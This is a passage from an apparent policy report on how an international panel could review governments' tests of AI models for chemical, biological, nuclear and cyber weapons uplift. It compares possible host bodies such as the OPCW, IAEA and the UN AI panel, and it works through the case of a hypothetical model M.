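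In its March report, the team called a laboratory origin for the virus "extremely unlikely". On the day the report came out, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had struggled to get raw data and the laboratory hypothesis needed more work. In July the WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China rejected the plan, and one of its senior health officials said the proposal showed arrogance towards science.

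The WHO later set up a permanent group of experts to continue the work. In June 2025 the group reported that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin. But it could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information on the laboratories' work and safety. China says it has shared what it has.

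The first team's design also deserved criticism, since the host country in effect obtained a veto over part of the report. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international half of the team, said later in 2021 that his Chinese counterparts had agreed to mention the laboratory hypothesis only if the report did not recommend specific studies of it.

The United States also attacked the WHO, which it accused of helping China cover up the outbreak. It suspended its payments over this in 2020 and left the organisation in January 2026, but neither move helped anyone obtain the missing records.

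Of the four cases, this one most resembles a document-only review of AI testing. The patient summaries that China offered are like the tables in A's report, and the raw data on the 174 patients are like A's transcripts. After more than five years, the experts still could not settle the question without China's records, and an AI model would be obsolete long before then.

### American opposition to AI panels

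The United States has already disputed the mandate of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly had agreed on the panel's terms of reference by consensus in August 2025. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote.

On 12 February 2026, 117 countries voted for the appointments to the UN's artificial intelligence panel, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. WTOP (2026) reports that Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

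The American delegate cited sovereignty and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The panel had not published anything yet, so she was objecting to its existence, not its findings. Her objection was also partly mistaken, because the panel has no power to regulate.

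Also in February, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* after supporting the first. In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged countries to see AI mainly as an opportunity and to pursue "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes the speech as a rejection of efforts to create a global framework.

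So far this opposition has done little damage. The UN panel still published its preliminary report in July, because it needed only existing research and its members' time. A review panel would be far more vulnerable, since the United States could decline to submit an assessment.

Other governments support the UN panel but want to limit its scope. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Russia's delegate told the panel's co-chairs in June that their report should cover only non-military uses of AI, and India's called for strict adherence to the agreed mandate. These are reasonable requests for a panel that summarises research, but a government could use similar wording to argue that foreign reviewers should not judge tests for weapons uplift.

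### Criticism from the panel's friends

Some of the strongest criticism of the UN panel comes from people who want it to succeed. In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues argued that the panel had not shown how it secures its independence from companies or governments. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

The panel names its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. But it does not give the amounts, say what conditions came with the funding or separate cash from in-kind help. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies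 it assesses.

The panel has safeguards. Its co-chairs told the Assembly in June that members update their disclosures of interest continually, that outsiders have limited access to meetings and documents, and that members raise any concern about undue influence with one another. But other people cannot check any of this. Besides declarations of interest, Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its methods and meeting summaries, and to set up a conflict-of-interest committee. They also want governments to pool their contributions, so that nobody can link a particular donor to a particular finding.

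Governments are partly to blame for the gaps. According to Oweke, who negotiated for developing countries, governments could not agree on detailed rules for the panel and adopted a vague resolution instead. They were also unwilling to let the UN's digital technology office run the secretariat. Yet Tucker and colleagues say the secretariat is now in that office, and they want a firewall between the office and the panel's scientific work.

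One way to separate fair criticism from an attack is to ask whether the complaint would still make sense if the experts had reached the opposite conclusion. Donors' conditions would matter whether the panel had called AI safe or dangerous. So would Ukraine's objection in February that the expert Russia had nominated helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The charge that Douma was staged fails this test because it disputes the experts' conclusion. The motive behind a complaint matters less. Russia would have been glad to embarrass the OPCW over Whelan's treatment, but the tribunal still found a real fault.

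### Why a finding of weak testing is easier to dispute

Suppose two laboratories each detect a nerve agent in 95% of contaminated samples and wrongly report it in 1% of clean ones, and their mistakes are independent. An observer who thought there was a 10% chance of contamination should be about 99.9% sure of it once both laboratories report the agent.

Suppose an AI panel fails half of all weak assessments and 10% of sound ones, as in the earlier example of 100 assessments. If one of A's allies thinks there is a 10% chance that A's testing is weak, it should raise that to only 36% after a bad verdict. B, which starts at 60%, should raise it to 88%. Both governments could be honest and still disagree about whether A's testing is weak, so A could keep its allies without lying.

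A laboratory can also keep part of a sample for a rival to analyse. If the panel finds that country A's elicitation was poor, it is claiming that a better team would have got more out of the model, but nobody has tested that claim. A can reply that the panel has no evidence that A's testers missed a single dangerous answer.

Critics have less to challenge when the facts are well established, but physical evidence does not settle every argument. At Douma, much of the dispute was about how the cylinders had got there.

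The panel should therefore separate facts that anyone can check from its own judgement. For example, it could first state that A spent $40 of computing per person, and that A's trial would have missed a doubling of the success rate more often than not. These findings are hard to attack because a critic can repeat the calculation, much as Muir Russell's team did with the temperature records. The panel should then give its judgement that A's elicitation was inadequate, which is easier to attack, and explain how the facts led to it.

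### Defences and what they cost

Britain urged the UN panel in February to agree on how it would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish those procedures. A review panel should do this before it opens its first assessment, so that A cannot say the panel invented its criteria to reach a particular result. However, A could then prepare its report to satisfy the published criteria and little else. A would also criticize any departure from the procedures, even a sensible one.

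Before the UN panel released its preliminary report, every member could add a dissenting statement at the end, but none did. Bengio told the Assembly that no member can veto the majority view. Letting members publish their dissent without giving them a veto is a good model, because a leaker gains little by revealing disagreements that the panel has already published.

It would also give A something to quote. If the eight reviewers in the earlier example needed five votes for a critical verdict, it would pass about 99.5% of the time. But at least one reviewer would dissent more often than not, and A would naturally present that person as the panel's only honest expert. The panel should explain from the start that it expects dissents, and publish them with favourable verdicts as well as critical ones. Silent protest is less useful to readers than a published dissent. When the WHO's expert group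 reported in 2025, one member had resigned and three others had asked for their names to be removed. The public could see that they were unhappy, but not exactly where they thought the analysis had gone wrong.

Multi-year funding and a reserve would keep the panel running if a government stopped paying. Suppose the panel costs $4 million a year and government A pays a quarter of that. If A stopped paying, a reserve of $4 million would cover the gap for four years. No government should pay much more than a quarter, and the panel should collect the money before it chooses which countries to review. Secure funding would also protect a panel that did poor work, so an outside review every few years, like the one the IPCC went through, would help.

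A fixed term makes it harder, but not impossible, to remove someone for an unwelcome finding. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general. The executive council's vote fell short of the required two-thirds majority, with 17 countries in favour, five against and 18 abstaining. A special conference of all member states then removed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions.

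In 2003, according to *Casenote*, a legal analysis of the case, the employment tribunal set aside the decision to remove Bustani before his fixed-term contract ended. He never returned to the job. Part-time reviewers would be even more vulnerable, because a term on the panel would not protect their jobs at home. Their employers should have to promise in writing not to punish them for a verdict. A fixed term also makes a lazy or biased reviewer harder to remove, so the rules should allow dismissal for misconduct, decided by people who do not work for governments.

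**No veto for the country under review.** A should have no vote on the verdict, the choice of evidence or whether the panel survives. The safest rule would continue the mandate automatically unless two-thirds of member states voted to end it. Russia could not have stopped the North Korea panel under such a rule. FATF needs consensus to name a country publicly, which shows how reluctant powerful states are to give up a veto. The United States or China might therefore refuse to join without one. If A would join only a panel it could veto, that panel might still be worth having for a trial period, provided that A could not change the text.

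The panel could give A two weeks to reply to the draft verdict, and print up to five pages of that reply alongside the final version. This would delay the verdict and give A's arguments a wider audience. But A's officials know their own tests better than any visitor, and sometimes they will be right. The panel should have to answer each factual correction in writing, even those that look like bluster, because the IPCC's chair was just as confident about its glacier claim, which turned out to be wrong.

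## Which international body could host the reviews?

Rules about vetoes, dissent and funding protect a review panel only if an organisation applies them. That organisation also has to pay the reviewers and secure the records of the country under review. No organisation has this job today, so governments would have to expand an existing body's mandate or create a new body.

A suitable host would pass seven tests:

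- The United States and China both belong to it, since their developers make most of the models worth worrying about.
- Its mandate covers the work, or its members would plausibly agree to extend it.
- It can bring together people who test AI and people who understand weapons.
- It can keep secrets, including from its own member states.
- It can finish a review in weeks or a few months, before the model is obsolete.
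- Its money does not depend on a donor who might dislike a verdict.
- The government under review cannot block the verdict.

| Possible host | US and China | Mandate | AI and weapons expertise | Secrets | Speed | Money | No veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| International testers' network | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
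| OPCW | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| IAEA | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| OECD | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| A new body | Open | Open | Open | Open | Not at first | Open | Open |

These are rough judgements, and "open" means that the founding governments would decide. The OPCW comes closest, but it deals only with chemicals.

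### What each body could do today

The OPCW has handled trade secrets for decades, and its members can outvote a government that objects. Its director-general could set up another temporary working group to describe a sound test of how much an AI model would help someone make chemical weapons. The group could probably also comment on the chemistry in an assessment that a government volunteered. A formal verdict on a country's testing would need a decision by the member states, as would any work on cyberattacks or on viruses and bacteria, because the Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxins but not living agents.

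The IAEA has far more experience of reviewing governments than of testing AI. Its nuclear security missions can already cover computer security, so a team could ask whether a country has prepared for AI-assisted attacks on its nuclear sites. Reviewing tests of how much AI could help someone build a nuclear weapon would need a new decision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the five countries it recognises as nuclear-armed to help others build nuclear weapons. Reviewers from most countries therefore could not see the most hazardous test questions, and only a few experts from nuclear-armed states could review them.

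Governments probably need a reviewer most in biology, the field with the weakest institution. The Biological Weapons Convention has no organisation to verify that countries comply, only a small support office in Geneva. Its members could already discuss AI testing at their meetings. Anything more would need consensus, so A could block a review before it began.

Scientists have at least tried out an advisory body for the convention. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* describes the trial run, which the partnership, a network of 150 academies, organised with its American counterpart. In the first stage of the design, experts from every member state can join an open discussion, and in the second, a smaller group studies the questions it raises. An online meeting in November 2023 stood in for the open stage. In February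 2024 the organisers brought the smaller group, 38 people from 32 countries, to Trieste in Italy for a two-day meeting on AI, the topic the organisers had chosen.

A scientist from the Pasteur Institute of Iran served as a rapporteur, and one from an American government laboratory played the part of science adviser. The participants thought that AI-assisted protein design was immediately relevant to the treaty and that a temporary group of specialists should examine it more closely. They endorsed the report informally and did not try to write recommendations. The trial is therefore decent evidence that scientists from rival states can discuss AI and biology, but it provides little evidence about whether they could agree that a particular government had done its testing badly. The academies also chose whom to invite, whereas governments would want a say in who joined the real body.

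The treaty's members were still considering that body in 2024, and it is unclear how much closer they are now to creating it. If they do, the open stage would work well for agreeing on criteria for uplift tests, but not at all for discussing A's transcripts.

The UN's scientific panel on AI could publish a brief on how to read an uplift trial without judging any country's assessment. On 22 November 2026 it released a brief on building countries' AI capacity, which recommends that they test systems in their own languages, according to allAfrica. To review A's assessment, the panel would need a new mandate from the General Assembly. Most governments might vote for one, but the United States opposed even the appointment of the panel's members and would be unlikely to hand over any records.

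Using the testers' network would require the smallest new decision, since ten members could agree to review one another's assessments. The network could also run a proficiency test under its current arrangements. But China is not a member, and many of the obvious reviewers work for the institutes they would be judging.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) assessed the network as a possible host for a related task, producing a yearly scientific report on advanced AI. The paper rated the network's global reach as weak and its competence as uncertain, because the institutes were so new. It rated the network as strong on robustness, meaning that political disputes were unlikely to distort its work. That rating looks too generous now that the United States has sat out one of the network's joint exercises.

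Pouget and colleagues rated the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, strong on competence and mixed on everything else. It has long produced yearly expert reports, and in 2024 it was piloting a reporting framework for AI companies. It could probably collect national assessments in a common format without much new authority. But weapons are outside its usual work, China is a "key partner" rather than a member, and decisions need the consensus of all members.

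The paper's other candidate was the International Science Council, a nongovernmental organisation that coordinates scientific bodies around the world. It did well on independence and inclusiveness. Secrecy was not one of the paper's four criteria, which makes sense for a report that summarises research, but it matters much more here. A seems unlikely to hand classified transcripts to a nongovernmental body that often gets its funding project by project.

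### Two designs for the UN

Pouget and colleagues argued that no single process could do both jobs well, so they wanted separate hosts for a broad UN process, in which governments help to write the text, and a faster one led by independent scientists. Governments are more likely to act on findings they have negotiated, but negotiation can soften the text and takes time. The UN's climate science panel typically needs five to seven years for a round of reports. If only one process were feasible, Pouget and colleagues thought a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

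*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, an Oxford white paper by Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), tried to serve both aims with one institution. It proposed a council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three years. A committee of 15 to 20 experts, without current ties to industry or government, would draft an annual report. Four working groups, including one on AI's capabilities and risks, would supply the material, and each could include up to three experts with industry ties. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote on its own, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, as would approving the report if the council could not reach consensus.

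With all 40 states voting, a two-thirds majority is 27 votes. This rule improves on consensus because no single country could block a summary of AI research. But if A sat on the council, it would need only 13 allies to block a verdict on its own testing, and a large country could probably find them. It would need 26 allies to rewrite the verdict. A review panel could sensibly adopt the footnotes, but it should leave out the votes on the text.

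The General Assembly adopted neither design. No council of states approves its panel's reports. This protects the findings from government interference but also gives governments less reason to defend them.

### What the politics of late 2026 allow

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI testing outside all of these bodies. In September 2026 the White House announced a bilateral dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify.

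US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific in November, before a summit in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is promising because officials who compare testing methods have to discuss what good testing looks like, but they can exchange methods for years without sharing any results.

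The main AI agreement that Bessent described after the summit concerned military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him as saying that the presidents wanted humans always to be involved when such decisions use AI. The two leaders may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is closer to what a review panel would need. On 9 November, its signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a particular focus on misuse in areas including cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). That could supply much of the common reporting table for uplift. Under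 the declaration, the testers' network can help make results more comparable, but no one has the task of reviewing a government's assessment.

The Dutch government's copy of the Call lists nine governments and nine companies. Four of those governments (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) belong to the testers' network. Two weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, allAfrica reports. He also wanted to make accepting the principles a condition of market access, which would give the Call some of the force of the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed.

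*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the Call by 10 November, although Bessent had joined the talks. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, so they have promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate", while their own government has made no such promise. A panel could perhaps get useful records from the two companies with Washington's tacit consent, but their signatures would probably not help much if Washington objected.

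The UN summit in Barbados on 23 November, which produced the call for talks on a risk framework, showed that others also want a say. Guterres pointed out that 111 of the countries at July's UN dialogue on AI had never before taken part in any discussion of the subject. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted buyers to be able to cut off a model in an emergency. Xinhua reported that participants also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister linked the summit to an appeal by the leaders of Finland and Norway for such control.

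The summit's Call to Action mostly asks for more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. That investment could eventually produce more qualified reviewers, though it would not itself create a reviewer. Many of these countries are also in state B's position: their citizens use A's models, but they have no institute that can test those models. A host that excluded these countries would therefore exclude much of the audience for its verdicts.

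### One host, several hosts or two founders

Governments could give all the reviews to one host, divide them among several hosts by type of weapon, or let the United States and China start a small group that others join later.

A single host could apply the same standards to every part of an assessment. But if A persuaded its allies to stop funding it, reviews of all four kinds of threat would suffer at once. No existing organisation could take on the whole job without a large change to its mandate.

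Dividing the work among several bodies would make better use of existing expertise. The OPCW would review chemical assessments and the IAEA nuclear ones, and both already have procedures for confidential material. A dispute over one kind of weapon would also be less likely to stop reviews of the others. But biology has only a proposed advisory body, and cyberattacks have no counterpart to the OPCW. Governments would therefore be starting with chemical and nuclear weapons, while much of the evidence of dangerous ability in current models concerns biology and cyberattacks.

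A small group of powerful states has the best chance of getting the most important governments to take part. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an executive council that begins with the United States and China and can add other powerful states. They want to keep it small because rules are easier to change when fewer governments have to agree. They also expect that the two countries could draw in nearly all the others by offering benefits such as access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, by imposing sanctions.

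Their council would have a much bigger job than a review panel. It would halt work towards superintelligence, partly by banning training runs above a set amount of computing, and they accept that the political will for this does not yet exist. Their route to wide membership also suits a ban better than a review, because sanctions might make B obey a limit on training but would not convince B that a review's verdict was correct.

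The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows that a small start can work. The G7 founded it in 1989 with 16 members, and it now has about 40, including China. The later members mostly accepted rules that others had written, and FATF's ratings still apply to many poorer countries that have no seat. An AI group could avoid some of this by starting with a few seats for countries without large AI developers.

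FATF's secretariat works from the OECD's headquarters in Paris, but FATF has its own members and rules, so China can belong to it without belonging to the OECD. An AI panel could have a similar arrangement with the OPCW in The Hague, renting secure rooms and borrowing chemists. The panel's own members would decide its mandate, so the OPCW's members would have to approve only the tenancy. If the founders set the panel up by political agreement, it could start much sooner than a treaty organisation. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to come into force after it opened for signature.

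### One model with two kinds of risk

Suppose A submits an assessment of a single closed model, M. The assessment reports a trial in which novices attempted laboratory work and a test in which M attacked a simulated company network. A concludes that M gives no dangerous uplift in either area. The same team prepared the trial and the test, so A's testers used a basic chat window for both.

A single host could send eight reviewers. A chair, a statistician and an elicitation expert would read the whole assessment, two biologists would read the biological half, two network defenders would read the cyber half, and an expert on past attacks would check the threat models. The network defenders would probably be the first to notice that M was tested through a chat window, since a serious cyber test lets the model run commands and read the results. They could tell the biologists that the same setup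 might have held M back in the novice trial too. The team might also ask about attacks that cross the two fields, such as using M to break into a biological supplier's computers and get round its customer checks.

If the work were split, each host would need its own chair, statistician and elicitation expert, so the review would take 11 people instead of eight in a field already short of experts. Neither team would clearly be responsible for the attack on the supplier. The biologists might also accept the chat window that the other team had rejected, and A would then quote the biologists. If each host had an independent 70% chance of finishing within three months, B would have only a 49% chance of getting both verdicts by then. A shared elicitation team and a joint deadline would fix much of this, but the two hosts would then be working almost as one.

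With today's institutions, B would get neither verdict. M raises biological and cyber concerns, and those are the two areas without a host.

A group led by the United States and China would probably handle the biological and cyber halves very differently. Neither government wants terrorists to make a pathogen, so each has a reason to help the other find weak biological tests. Cyber records are much more sensitive, because they can reveal methods that both governments might want for their own spies and armed forces. If A were the United States, it might let Chinese reviewers read the novice trial's transcripts under supervision but offer them only a summary of the network test. China would have less to offer in return, because many of its leading models are open-weight.

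The two governments might also go easy on each other. If American reviewers expected China to answer a harsh verdict with one of its own, they would be tempted to write a mild one, and so would the Chinese. B would then receive a favourable verdict that looked more convincing than it should because two rivals had signed it. Third-country reviewers with the power to publish a dissent would make such leniency harder, so the group should include them in its first review instead of waiting for other states to join.

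The most workable arrangement for M would probably be a small new body, founded by both powers and several other countries, that rents rooms at an existing organisation. Its first verdict might cover only the novice trial and mark the network test as "not reviewed" if A refused to share the logs. B would then know that M's hacking ability had still not been independently reviewed.
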